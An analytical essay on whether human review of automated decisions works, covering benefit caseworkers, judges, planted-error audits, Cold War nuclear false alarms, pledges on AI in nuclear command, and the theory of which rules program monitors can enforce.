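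The evidence on judges is similar. Green notes that Indiana's supreme court relied on judges' discretion much as Wisconsin's did in the Loomis case, so it matters how well judges use it. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, reports that judges followed one widely used pretrial score 70% of the time. It also describes a study of 62 judges in which a minority outperformed the algorithm. These judges seem to have made better use of facts that the algorithm lacked, and they were less likely to release people charged with violence against an adult. Rambjer points out that, across all the judges, discretion made the predictions less accurate.

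*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is the broadest summary, pooling 106 experiments. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but about 0.23 standard deviations worse than either people or the AI alone, whichever was better. Adding a person tended to help when people were better than the AI at the task and to hurt when the AI was better. The losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks, while content-creation tasks tended to benefit.

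The most recent of those experiments appeared in mid-2023. Models have become much better since, so involving a person probably now lowers accuracy on many tasks where it didn't before. The average applies less well to reviewers who can get information the AI doesn't have, as the hotline staff could.

### Why the overrule rate proves so little

Agencies often know how many outputs their staff overrule and little else about how well they review. With the error rate *e*, the catch rate *c* and the false alarm rate *f* as before,

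overrule rate = *e* × *c* + (1 − *e*) × *f*.

An agency can't work out from the overrule rate alone how often the software is wrong, how often reviewers catch its errors, or how often they overrule correct decisions. Even if the agency knew the error rate, very different reviewers could produce the same overrule rate. If software makes 10,000 decisions, 3% of them wrong, and staff overrule 3%, the 300 overruled decisions could include all of the wrong ones or none of them.

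| Wrong outputs among the 300 overruled | Catch rate | Errors missed | Correct outputs overruled | Errors after review |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 300 | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 150 | 50% | 150 | 150 | 300 |
| 0 | 0% | 300 | 300 | 600 |

In the middle row, 10,000 reviews leave exactly as many errors as there were at the start. In the bottom row, review doubles them.

In a well-known example, staff at Poland's job centres changed fewer than one in a hundred of an algorithm's classifications, according to the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group. In Spain, the auditing organisation Eticas found that police kept the score from VioGén, which assesses the risk of further domestic violence, in about 95% of cases. Critics cite such figures as proof of rubber-stamping. They may well be right about Poland, but better evidence than the low rate is that some managers there discouraged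 changes.

A low override rate becomes informative once someone has measured the errors independently, because staff cannot catch more errors than the number of outputs they overrule. If 10% of the Polish classifications were wrong and staff changed 0.6%, they caught at most 6% of the errors. A high override rate is not reassuring by itself either. The Swedish caseworkers overruled their algorithm far more often than the Polish staff did, and on average they made the results worse.

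### Planted errors

Planting known errors among real outputs, as airports do with X-ray images, measures the catch rate directly. The result can flatter the reviewers, though, if the planted errors are easier to spot than the software's own. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, proposes a simple check for software testing that would also work in an office:

ratio = share of the system's own errors missed ÷ share of independently planted errors missed.

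A ratio of 1 suggests that the reviewer and the system fail independently. If the ratio is higher, they tend to fail on the same cases.

Suppose half of all benefit claims are easy and half are hard. The software gets 1% of the easy ones and 9% of the hard ones wrong, and reviewers catch 90% of the errors in easy claims and 30% of those in hard ones. If the agency tests reviewers by planting equal numbers of errors in easy and hard claims, they will catch 60% of the planted errors. But 90% of the software's own errors are in hard claims, so reviewers catch only 36% of the errors it makes. The agency would therefore overestimate how many errors its reviewers catch. Copying the planted errors from mistakes the software has actually made would reduce the gap.

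Planting errors can also make reviewers more alert than usual. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people look for tools in cluttered images. The searchers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did and 30% when only one in a hundred did. An agency that plants errors in a tenth of its files may therefore find that reviewers catch a larger share of errors during the test than they usually do. It could plant fewer errors and run the test for longer, or keep planting them permanently so that reviewers stay alert.

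### Recording the reviewer's own judgement first

Planted errors show how many errors reviewers miss but not why. To find out why, an agency can have officials record their own decision before they see the software's, then record a final one. *Man and machine* cites an experiment in which participants changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice, which suggests that people who have already committed to an answer don't readily defer.

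Suppose officials decide 1,000 claims, then see the software's answers and decide again. Of the 50 claims the software gets wrong, officials decide 40 (80%) correctly at first but only 25 (50%) after seeing its answer, so deference to the software causes 15 more wrong decisions. On the 950 claims the software gets right, officials' wrong decisions fall from 95 to 15.

| Who decides | Errors in 1,000 claims |
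|---|---:|
| Officials alone | 105 |
| Software alone | 50 |
| Officials after seeing the software's answer | 40 |

In this invented case, the officials' deference causes 15 errors and prevents 80, and the final decisions are better than those the officials or the system would make alone. A policy that simply discouraged deference might make the decisions worse.

As Ghanem points out, having the official record a decision before seeing the software's also keeps the official's check independent. An agency that can't afford to assess every claim fully could do so for a random sample.

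### Auditing the agreements

Most quality checks cover the cases where staff and software disagreed. The errors that staff missed are all among the cases where the two agreed, so an audit has to include those too.

Suppose staff overrule 300 of 10,000 outputs. Auditors recheck all 300 and find that 180 of the overrides were right. They also recheck a random 970 of the 9,700 outputs that staff accepted and find 12 errors, which implies about 120 among all the accepted outputs. The software therefore made roughly 300 errors, and staff caught 180 of them, or 60%. Staff also overruled 120 correct outputs. Together with the 120 missed errors, that leaves about 240 wrong decisions after review, only a fifth fewer than before. Because the sample contained only 12 errors, the true catch rate could be anywhere from about 46% to 74%. At fifteen minutes a file, the audit takes about 318 hours, compared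 with 2,500 to review all the outputs again.

Auditors have to reach their own answer without seeing the automated decision, and a second AI cannot necessarily replace them. In *Beyond accuracy*, Yorke (2026) had eight set-ups of GPT-4o sort 1,200 questions to British prime ministers by topic. Each set-up matched the human coders' label for about 70% of the questions. All eight gave the same label to roughly 900 questions, but 191 of those labels differed from the human coders'. A public body that sent a person only the outputs on which the set-ups disagreed would not have checked those 191.

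### Changes that might improve review

Telling reviewers to be careful seems to have little effect. The recruiters and bankers saw an explanation on every screen and, where it applied, an explicit warning about discrimination, but they followed the biased advice as often as the fair advice.

Giving reviewers access to information that the software lacks or has misread is more promising. Such access probably explains why the Allegheny staff did so well with scores that were too low, although no one has tested its effect separately. An agency could do so cheaply by giving half of its officials direct access to the bank statements behind the software's figures.

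Making errors more common clearly raises the catch rate. In the experiment with the tools, raising the share of images that contained a tool from 1% to 10% raised the catch rate from 70% to 84%. Later work by the same laboratory found that the main reason was that people became more willing to report a tool, so false alarms rose too. The extra false alarms can outweigh the extra catches. If 1% of outputs are wrong, catching 14 more of every hundred errors means catching 14 more per 10,000 outputs. An increase in *f* of 0.15 percentage points would cancel this out, unless a missed error does more harm than a wrong override.

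Requiring approval to overrule the software can prevent careless overrides, but it also discourages justified ones. Sweden required a committee's approval for some changes, and Allegheny required a supervisor's approval to decline a mandatory investigation. Allegheny staff investigated 57% of the calls mistakenly labeled mandatory.

An agency could instead choose its reviewers by their results. If only a fifth of caseworkers improve on the algorithm, it could let them overrule it freely and ask the others to refer doubtful cases to them. Some caseworkers will score well by luck, especially if they have handled few cases. Rambjer corrected for this by adjusting each caseworker's result towards the average, and an agency would have to do the same or test its top scorers again on new cases.

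Reviewing fewer outputs more thoroughly might also help. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), experts in psychology and computer science had 20 minutes to check the marks that OpenAI's o4-mini model had given to 82 student answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer anyway, and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about concentrating on borderline marks, or on the kinds of answer where the AI tended to award undeserved points. The researchers studied how participants experienced the work and did not report how many errors the participants caught. Targeted checking would also leave some cases unread, which is a serious objection where each applicant is entitled to have a person consider their case.

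Targeting review at doubtful outputs requires a reliable way to identify them, and Yorke's experiment suggests that confidence scores can be unreliable for this purpose. Yorke applied a rule that would send any output with a confidence score below 0.99 to a person. The rule selected 0.9% of outputs in one set-up and 41.0% in another, although the two set-ups were almost equally accurate. With 100,000 outputs and fifteen minutes per review, the first set-up would require 225 hours of review and the second 10,250. An agency could change its need for reviewers forty-fold by rewording a prompt, without anyone deciding that the outputs had become safer.

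### When the reviewer can't judge the output

All of these changes assume that a competent person could recognise a wrong output. De-Arteaga and colleagues contrast mislabelling a photo of a dog as a cat, which anyone can correct, with forecasting which children are at risk. The forecast concerns something that has not happened yet, and statistical models usually predict such things better than people do.

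The outcome of a single case can't show whether its risk score was accurate. If the software puts a child's risk at 20% and nothing happens, the score may still have been right. Accuracy can only be checked across groups of cases. Of 1,000 children with a 20% score, about 200 should turn out to have needed help, and if the real number is 350, the scores are too low. An analyst can discover this without being able to predict any individual case, but it takes months or years and doesn't help the children already assessed.

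A reviewer who can't judge a forecast can still check what went into it. Someone who opens the file can see that the database has returned a zero for a family with a long history of referrals. An official handling Lena's claim can't easily tell whether a model has correctly predicted her future income, but can see that Lena doesn't have €415,000.

Programmers face the same difficulty with software that writes or tests code. Ghanem cites an experiment in which people who used an AI assistant wrote less secure code than those who didn't, and were more likely to believe it was secure. Their confidence therefore didn't show whether they had reviewed the code well. Other tools, including mathematical proofs, can reliably check for the kinds of fault they cover. Ghanem thinks three jobs remain for people, none of which requires approving each output: deciding what the system is supposed to do,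 answering for the result, and stopping the system as a last resort.

### An experiment that would settle the dispute

Courts have shown that a randomised trial is possible in serious cases. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) analysed early data from the first trial that randomly determined whether a judge would see a pretrial risk score. The preliminary results suggested that the score's recommendations might be harsher than necessary. A trial like this can show how a score changes decisions, but not directly whether judges catch wrong scores, because nobody knows for certain which scores are wrong.

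A benefits agency could avoid this problem by running the trial on old claims with known answers. No claimant would be at risk, because the claims would already have been decided. The agency would randomly divide working officials into four groups, two with 84 seconds per claim and two with 15 minutes. Within each pair, one group would see the software's recommendation at the start and the other only after recording a decision.

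Each group would need to review about 100 wrong outputs to distinguish a catch rate of 40% from one of 60%, and about 2,300 correct outputs to distinguish a wrong-override rate of 1% from one of 2%. Both numbers would have to be somewhat larger in practice, because decisions by the same official tend to be similar. The agency should publish the catch rate and the wrong-override rate for each group of officials, broken down by type of claimant.

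Suppose officials with fifteen minutes for each decision caught 80% of the errors and wrongly overruled 1% of the correct outputs. If the software is normally wrong 3% of the time, review would cut the errors in 10,000 decisions from 300 to about 157 (60 that officials missed and 97 that they introduced). Critics of human approval would then have to accept that it works when the agency pays for enough review time. If officials with 84 seconds caught only 20% of the errors, supporters would have to stop defending offices that allow so little time.

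If officials with fifteen minutes and full access to the file also caught only 20% of the errors, the agency would do better to spend the money on improving the software and auditing its results. If a few officials caught nearly all the errors despite the low average, the two sides could work out how to find those officials instead of arguing about whether people can review software.

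## Whether a final human decision is enough: nuclear command

An official who doubts a claimant's savings can check the bank statement, but a president warned of incoming missiles has no comparable record to check, because almost everything known about the attack comes from satellites, radars and computers. The President still has to order any launch in response, so there is a human in the loop. How much this protects against a false warning depends on what evidence reaches the President, and when.

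### From sensor to silo

The table returns to Blair's timeline for an attack with Russian land-based missiles and adds what people rely on at each step.

| Step | Minutes after launch | What people go by |
|---|---:|---|
| First warning report | 1–4 | Infrared satellite data |
| Alert to the President and advisers | 4–9 | The early-warning teams' report |
| Options and decision | 9–17 | A spoken briefing and prepared war plans |
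| Radar check | 10–15 | Ground radars |
| Launch order | by 20 | The President's identification code |
| Launch from silos | 22 | A coded message |

*On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026), a study of the American nuclear command system, describes the safeguards on giving and carrying out a launch order. The President has to give codes from a card, two people have to confirm each critical action, and electronic locks prevent anyone from arming most weapons without authorisation. These safeguards let a launch crew establish that the President sent the order, but not whether the attack that prompted it is real. Nobody can disable a land-based missile after launch.

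Estimates of the time available differ partly because they measure different things. NTI starts with a 30-minute flight and subtracts the time needed to launch, 12 minutes for submarines and two for silos, which leaves 18 to 28 minutes for warning and decision together. The 18-minute figure is misleading as a deadline, because a submarine hidden at sea doesn't have to fire before the warheads land. Blair told The Japan Times (2017) that the President would have at most 10 minutes for the decision alone. Missiles from submarines near the coast could arrive in 15 minutes, which might leave almost no time to decide.

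The radar data arrives after the satellite data, and so late that the President has only two to seven minutes to decide using both.

### Why a second kind of sensor helps

Satellites detect the heat of a missile's engine, while radars track the missile itself. In their report *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, US senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) call this combination a critical feature of the warning system. Something other than a missile may look like a rocket plume on an infrared sensor, but it is unlikely to look like a missile on radar as well.

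Suppose satellites produce 100 convincing false alarms for every real attack, and radars confirm 95% of real attacks but only one in 1,000 of the false alarms. Among the alarms that radars confirm, real attacks then outnumber false ones by more than nine to one (0.95 to 0.1). If the radars detect nothing when an attack should be visible to them, the odds are about 2,000 to one that the alarm is false.

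Now suppose both sets of data pass through the same faulty computer, which makes the radars appear to confirm half of the false alarms. An alarm with two apparent sources would then be false about 50 times as often as it was real. All these figures are invented, but they show why an officer needs to know how the second report was produced before treating it as confirmation.

A second sensor can't resolve every uncertainty, either. In March 1980 the Soviet Union launched four missiles from submarines as part of troop training, and the estimated path of one seemed to include the United States. Confirming that the missiles were real would not have shown where they were going.

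### Test data on the live screens, 1979

On 9 November 1979, screens at the main American command posts showed a massive Soviet attack. These posts included those of NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that assesses warnings, and the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles. Ten fighters took off, as did the aircraft from which a president would direct a nuclear war, though the President was not aboard.

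The attack was a simulation that NORAD had been using to test software. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents with commentary, disputes the common story that someone loaded the wrong tape. The simulated data had moved into the live display in a way that NORAD could not reproduce.

Sensors exposed the error quickly. A declassified memorandum published by the National Security Archive records that officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed anomalies in less than sixty seconds, because they received some sensor data directly. The State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the U.S. Mission* to NATO reports that all commands had correctly identified the data as false within six minutes.

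Robert Gates later retold a story about these alarms involving his former colleague Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser. In his account, an aide woke Brzezinski at 3 a.m. to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called again to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski was convinced that the United States had to hit back. One minute before he planned to call Carter, the aide reported that other warning systems had detected nothing.

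The Archive dates this call to the 1979 alarm, but Kimball (2019), of the Arms Control Association, dates it to 3 June 1980. The later date fits the hour of the call better, because PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* puts the start of the 1979 alarm shortly before 9 a.m. If Gates's account is right, then on either date a senior, experienced official believed the warning until he learned of the readings from other sensors.

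### The stray 2s of June 1980

At about 2:25 a.m. on 3 June 1980, a screen at Strategic Air Command (SAC) showed two missiles launched from submarines. Eighteen seconds later it showed 200. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) uses declassified documents to reconstruct what followed. Within about two minutes SAC had ordered bomber crews to start their engines, although NORAD, the supposed source of the numbers, had detected nothing. SAC's screen cleared and then showed 2,020 land-based missiles. At 2:37 a screen at the Pentagon showed 200 submarine missiles and, soon afterwards, 220 land-based missiles that had supposedly already landed.

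Air Force personnel told Hart and Goldwater's investigators that every command post had recognised the data as false within minutes. The sensors showed no missiles, the numbers did not change as they would in a real attack, and the data showed different attacks at different command posts.

NORAD constantly sent test messages to the other command posts to check that the lines worked. These messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the numbers of missiles would go. A faulty chip worth less than 50 cents replaced some of the zeros with 2s. NORAD's staff had no display of what their system was sending. The chip may not explain everything, since a screen had briefly shown 9,000 missiles six days earlier.

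The alert continued after the error was recognised. At 2:49 the Pentagon's duty officer called a "threat assessment conference", the second of three levels of emergency call, which brings in more senior people. Two minutes later a command aircraft took off in the Pacific. The conference ended at 2:57, 32 minutes after the first false reading, by which time a real land-based missile would have arrived. Hart and Goldwater say that the duty officer called the conference to make sure everyone knew there was no threat. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* finds this explanation far too generous, and concludes that the checklist was followed despite what the operators already knew.

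On 6 June the fault recurred while NORAD was trying to reproduce it. SAC sent its crews to their aircraft again and kept them on alert for 13 minutes after the emergency call ended.

NORAD then changed the line-check message so that it no longer resembled an attack warning, and gave its staff a display of outgoing messages. SAC told its duty officer to compare NORAD's report with the direct sensor data under most conditions, instead of alerting the crews at any sign of attack. He already had access to this data, but his instructions had not required him to use it first.

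### Five missiles from Montana, 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in command of a Soviet bunker that checked warnings from a new satellite system. The system reported one American missile launch, then four more. Petrov decided the alarm was false.

Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000) suggest in *False alarm, nuclear danger* that high clouds over a missile base in Montana reflected sunlight straight into the satellite's infrared sensors, and that the system reported more launches as more clouds did so. If they are right, the five reports were little more than one piece of evidence, because they had a common cause.

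Petrov thought that the United States would start a war only with a massive attack, and he distrusted the satellites. Physics Today notes that the more reliable ground radars showed nothing unusual. This was weak evidence at first, because the radars could detect missiles only some minutes after the satellites could. Petrov therefore had to rely more on judgement than the Americans did in 1979 and 1980.

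Petrov did not control any missiles, and several higher command centres would also have assessed the warning, so saying that he alone prevented a nuclear war probably goes too far. He still reached the right answer under great pressure. He believed that the investigators then tried to make him a scapegoat, which would fit the pattern of blame that Elish describes.

His argument about five missiles would also be less convincing today. Hays describes American planning for limited nuclear strikes and suggests that Russia may find limited use increasingly attractive. If a small attack is plausible, a low missile count no longer shows that a warning is false.

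### How reassuring is this record?

Hart and Goldwater conclude that the system worked in June 1980 because people correctly evaluated the false data and prevented any irrevocable reaction. But the General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, reported in *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) that the false warnings had nearly caused an international crisis, and testified four years later that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions".

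They disagree mainly about the alert measures. Starting a bomber's engines is reversible, and a bomber kept on the ground until an attack is confirmed may be destroyed there. But the other side may notice the preparations. When journalists asked whether an American alert could set off a Soviet one, an unnamed defence official could say only that he or she hoped the Soviet system had equally good safeguards.

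The record also gives little evidence of how people would handle a real attack. Brzezinski (1978), in *Questions From Your NMCC Visit*, told Carter that one radar network had produced seven false alarms since 1960, and that NORAD's commander had reported "no" confidence in each. All seven judgments were correct, but a commander who always reported "no" would also have been correct every time. From January 1979 to June 1980, officers held 147 conferences to evaluate possible threats to North America, or about two a week. None of these threats turned out to be an attack, so the officers got practice only in dismissing alarms.

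The best-supported lesson is that review worked when people had evidence that the fault had not affected and trusted that evidence enough to contradict the screen. If the same officers had relied on a single combined display, they would have lost much of what helped them in 1979 and 1980.

### What is known about Perimeter

In the 1980s the Soviet Union developed a system called Perimeter because its leaders feared that an American strike might kill them or cut their communications before they could retaliate. According to the National Security Archive, Perimeter could launch a semi-automatic strike under specified conditions, such as nuclear explosions and a loss of contact with the leadership. A few officers in a deep bunker could then launch rockets that would transmit launch orders to missiles in their silos.

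On this account, Perimeter had humans in the loop, but they would have had little to review. Cut off from their superiors, they would have depended on the system to show whether the conditions were met. However, leaders who trusted Perimeter to retaliate after their deaths would have had less reason to launch on an uncertain warning.

The Archive, drawing largely on David Hoffman's book *The Dead Hand*, says that Perimeter may have been operational as late as the early 1990s and that only declassified Russian records could show how it developed. Claims about how much of the system is automatic today need better evidence than this account provides.

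### What the nuclear powers have promised

The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* (2026) collects statements from seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except Israel and North Korea. Pakistan supports the principle of meaningful human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. The other six have made commitments of different scope.

| State | Date | What people are to control |
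|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | June 2022 | Its nuclear weapons, politically, whatever AI its strategic systems use |
| United States, United Kingdom, France | August 2022 | All actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use |
| United States, China | November 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons |
| China | November 2025 | All relevant weapons systems, with people ultimately responsible |
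| India | February 2026 | Decisions regarding nuclear weapons |
| United States | May 2026 | "Informing and executing" the President's decisions to start or end nuclear use |
| Russia | May 2026 | The nuclear field generally, where human judgement plays "a decisive role" |

Suppose an AI system combines satellite and radar data, puts the probability of an attack at 92% and drafts three responses, and the President picks one. This satisfies the 2024 American and Chinese statement, because a person made the decision. The 2022 wording is stricter. The assessment is surely critical to informing the decision, so people would have to control that too. But the paper calls only for "human control and involvement", and a government could argue that an officer who reads out the 92% figure is involved.

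Section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025 makes it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle of "requiring positive human actions" in carrying out the President's decisions. The policy also covers nuclear safeguards and the validation of messages from commanders. This wording would rule out software that launches missiles by itself, but it does much less to restrict software that persuades a president to launch them.

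The American and Russian pledges of May 2026 appeared in their national reports to a conference reviewing the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Kimball (2026) reports in *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* that the conference was the third in a row to end without an agreed outcome.

On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a non-binding resolution on AI in nuclear command, control and communications. It urges nuclear states to publish policies affirming that such systems "will remain subject to human control and oversight" and will not start decisions on nuclear use by themselves. Unlike the 2024 statement, the resolution covers the systems that inform the decision.

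The nuclear powers have not agreed on what human control means, and the Arms Control Association knows of no active talks between the major ones on how to put it into practice. Russia has opposed using terms such as "meaningful human control" in international agreements because international law does not clearly define them. Russia is right that the terms are undefined, though the objection is also convenient for a state that wants few constraints.

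Checking compliance would be even harder. Satellite images can show how many missile silos there are, but not whether an officer in a bunker sees the radar data or only a summary of it.

### AI in early warning

Computers have helped filter warning data since the 1950s, and by the 1970s American satellites were automatically distinguishing missile plumes from their background. So the choice is how much more to automate. Hays thinks well-designed AI could make warnings clearer, giving leaders more time to confer. It could help distinguish missiles from space debris and from reflected sunlight, which probably caused the 1983 alarm.

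If software could provide by minute two the confidence that teams now reach by minute four, leaders would have two more minutes for a decision that NTI thinks may get only two or three. Better detection could also reassure leaders during a crisis that no attack was under way.

The first opposing argument is that software combining every sensor into one assessment may give every command post the same wrong answer. This could happen if an attacker has corrupted its training data or if it meets conditions its designers did not foresee, even though it may ordinarily be more accurate than any single sensor. In June 1980, one clue to the error was that command posts were seeing different numbers. A system that showed them all the same numbers would have removed that clue without correcting the error.

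In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025) is less worried about machines that launch weapons than about false confidence in the information leaders receive. Shanahan, a retired general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, points out that AI used in ordinary intelligence work can influence a nuclear decision without the President knowing. Automation bias would make this worse, and the pressure of a crisis might strengthen that bias. Shanahan also expects benefits from AI, including better warning and safer warheads.

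Shanahan judged the language models of September 2025 too brittle for intelligence analysis that informs nuclear decisions. Models have improved greatly since, but nobody can test one on a real nuclear missile attack, because there has never been one. Engineers can measure how often a model mistakes clouds for missiles. To estimate how well it would recognise an attack, they have to rely on simulations and missile tests, and an enemy would try to make a real attack look different from those.

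Faster analysis may not give leaders more time, either. If both sides speed up, each may expect the other to act sooner. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) reports on a meeting of more than 60 specialists, where one panellist argued that delay can itself reduce tension by leaving room for diplomacy. The participants saw both dangers and benefits in AI for monitoring and warning, and they wanted people and software tested together as a team. Accurate software could still lead to worse decisions if officers stopped consulting the radar.

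Separate channels would address part of this concern. An AI system could present its assessment while officers continued to receive satellite and radar data through equipment that did not depend on it. The officers would need time and training to use the data, and permission to disagree with the system. This arrangement would cost more than a single display and would sometimes give officers conflicting information, which could be confusing but is valuable if one channel is wrong.

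### Barriers between warning and launch

Kimball proposes automated "firebreaks" that would block any action leading to nuclear use unless a human approved it. Early-warning AI would remain physically disconnected from launch authority, and no AI would select nuclear targets. States would also report regularly to an expert body on how they use AI in nuclear command. He also proposes independent audits in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (Kimball, 2026).

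A physical gap between warning and launch is worth having. It is the simplest kind of automatic limit, and it would hold even if the warning software failed in an unforeseen way. It should also need little change where launch already requires people to act. The ban on selecting targets goes further, because it keeps software from narrowing the President's choices. The Federation of American Scientists' report also suggests requiring new tests and approval before anyone uses a support tool for a more dangerous task. This would stop software bought for maintenance or image sorting from gradually coming to be used for advice on launches.

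None of these barriers stops a false warning from convincing the President, who decides whether to launch. Reporting and audits could help if they covered whether independent evidence reaches the people who assess a possible attack, but governments would have to show outsiders some of their most secret systems.

### Giving the President longer

A more direct remedy is to stop planning to launch missiles before the incoming warheads land. American planners adopted the option of launching early because the silos were vulnerable. Documents published by the National Security Archive (2019) include a 1968 history in which Strategic Air Command considered firing on warning "the best military answer" to a possible submarine attack on the silos. The option entered official war plans under Carter and Reagan. A 1975 study by the research organisation RAND estimated that the missiles would take about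 seven minutes after a presidential decision to reach high altitude, so they need lead time to escape the incoming warheads.

In *Loose cannons*, Blair (2020), a former missile launch officer, wanted to remove both launch on warning and first use of nuclear weapons from the President's options. He would have relied instead on retaliation after an attack, directed by a command system robust enough to survive it. By his timeline, waiting for the first warheads to land would give the President at least ten more minutes. If the submarines and the command system survived, the President could take hours to decide.

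Waiting also provides the best independent evidence of whether an attack is real. At about 2:40 a.m. on 3 June 1980, a screen at the Pentagon showed 220 missiles as having already hit the United States. Because there had been no explosions, the warning could not have stayed credible for long, however sophisticated the display.

If the attack is real and the President waits, the United States could lose many of its land-based missiles, and the President might be killed or unable to reach the submarines. Ford (2010), in *Playing for Time on the Edge of the Apocalypse*, sets out the criticisms of launch on warning and the reply based on deterrence. The reply is that an enemy who expects to destroy the silos without an immediate response may be more tempted to try. Hays notes that the United States deliberately leaves its intentions unclear, so that no attacker can count on it to wait.

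The deterrence argument is much weaker when a country has missile submarines that an enemy cannot find, though it would become stronger if AI made submarines easier to track, as Shanahan fears it might. The argument also omits the risk that a president might launch missiles because of a false alarm. Chambers and colleagues note that the president is free to wait, but that freedom means little if the briefing presents waiting as the loss of a third of the country's nuclear forces. Waiting would be much easier to choose if the plan treated it as the normal response.

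I think a country whose submarines and command system can survive an attack would do more for human control by ending prompt launch than by making another pledge to keep a person in the loop. Nobody would have to inspect an algorithm. A rival could not easily verify the change in war plans, but the change would reduce the country's own risk of launching by mistake even if nobody believed it had been made.

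### Testing the pledges

Governments could test human control with unannounced exercises. Teams of officers and stand-ins for the President would face both simulated attacks and false warnings. In some exercises, the AI assessment would be wrong while the direct sensor data was right. Other teams would work without AI. The organisers would record how often each team asked for independent evidence, rejected a false warning or missed a simulated attack.

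The exercises would have to run on separate equipment, since simulated data on a live system caused the 1979 alarm. NORAD built a separate test centre afterwards for this reason.

If teams with AI rejected more false warnings than teams without it, and missed no more real attacks, critics would have to accept that AI can strengthen human control. If the teams with AI followed it even when the radar contradicted it, their governments could keep every pledge to leave the final decision to a human and still launch by mistake.

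Good results from exercises would be weaker evidence than bad ones. If teams handled 300 false warnings without a mistaken launch, their true failure rate could still be as high as about 1%. At that rate, with one serious false alarm every ten years, the chance of a mistaken launch over a century would be roughly 10%. People in an exercise also know that no city will be destroyed if they are wrong, so they may act differently in a real alarm.

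Other countries would also need some reason to believe the results. States could begin by agreeing that "informing" a decision includes assessing an attack, and that at least two kinds of sensor data must reach people by separate routes. They could then demonstrate such routes to one another on equipment that contains no secret data. A state that did this would give its rivals some evidence of human control beyond its word.

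## What output filtering can and cannot guarantee

A physical gap between a warning system and a missile silo is an output filter that blocks everything. Most filters have to pass nearly every output and stop only the bad ones. A supplier who promises that such a filter will prevent some harm is making three claims: that the filter enforces its stated rule, that the rule covers the harm, and that the information the filter uses is true.

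Suppose Lena's benefits agency installs a filter that blocks any refusal on financial grounds if the applicant's recorded savings are below €10,000. The filter can work without a single mistake and still let Lena's refusal through, because her record wrongly says she has €415,000. Another applicant, whose record correctly shows €12,000, qualifies for benefits under a hardship rule. The filter lets that refusal through too, because it doesn't account for hardship. Engineers can often prove that a filter enforces its rule, but someone has to check the law and the applicants' actual circumstances to find out whether the rule is adequate and the records are true.

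### Rules that a filter can enforce by stopping a program

*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) works out which rules can be enforced by a monitor that can only observe a program's steps and stop the program before a step that would break the rule. Firewalls and most access controls in operating systems work this way. The monitor has a record of what the program has done and what it is about to do, but no information about what it would do later.

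Such a monitor can enforce only *safety properties*, which are rules that some bad thing never happens. The exact condition is that

if a run breaks the rule, it does so within a finite number of steps, and nothing that follows can repair the breach.

One of Schneider's example policies forbids a program to send messages after it has read a file. The monitor only has to record whether the program has read a file. If it has, the monitor stops the program when it next tries to send a message.

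Output filtering cannot enforce a rule that something good will eventually happen. Schneider considers a seller who takes payment for a service. Once the customer has paid, a monitor can stop the seller from doing anything except deliver the service, but if the seller does nothing, the monitor has nothing to block. Similarly, a benefits agency can block outputs to enforce "never stop a payment until a month after the letter", but blocking outputs alone can't ensure that every eligible applicant eventually gets paid. An applicant who has waited two years might still get the money tomorrow, so there is never a moment when the agency has definitely broken the rule.

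A monitor can enforce even a safety property only if every relevant step passes through it and the program cannot tamper with it. A program may have many ways to send a message, some obscure, and the rule about files holds only if its definition of "send" covers them all. Monitors also combine easily. An agency that runs one monitor to cap each payment and another to cap the daily total enforces both rules.

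### Holding actions back and adding new ones

A monitor can do more if it may also hold back the program's actions and insert its own. In *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005) require the output of such a monitor to always obey the rule (*soundness*), which means a catch rate of 100%. They also require a run that already obeys the rule to keep the same effect (*transparency*), so there are no false alarms.

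One rule requires a program that takes any action to eventually carry out an audit. A monitor that can only stop the program can't enforce this rule, because a program that hasn't done the audit may still do so. A monitor that can hold actions back lets the program continue as if they had happened, then releases them once the audit is done. If the audit never happens, the actions never take effect. Databases handle transactions similarly, so that a transfer can't take money out of one account without adding it to another.

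This works only for actions that can wait. For example, the monitor can't report an email as sent while holding it back if the program needs the recipient's reply before it can continue. Delay is also a problem when an action's effect depends on its timing, as with a car's steering. A benefits agency, however, could hold back a day's debt notices until someone had checked a sample.

A monitor also can't always insert an action, because it may lack something the action requires, such as a secret key. For example, a payment system could automatically make a provisional payment to anyone whose appeal had gone unanswered for 30 days, but it couldn't insert a properly reasoned decision on the appeal.

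### Events that a filter cannot block

A monitor that can only stop an agency's software can't enforce the rule "Answer every appeal within 30 days". On day 31 the breach is obvious and nobody can undo it, but the monitor can't prevent day 31 from arriving. Schneider recognised this problem, and *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) built it into the theory by separating the steps that a monitor can block from events that it can only observe, such as a failure or the tick of a clock.

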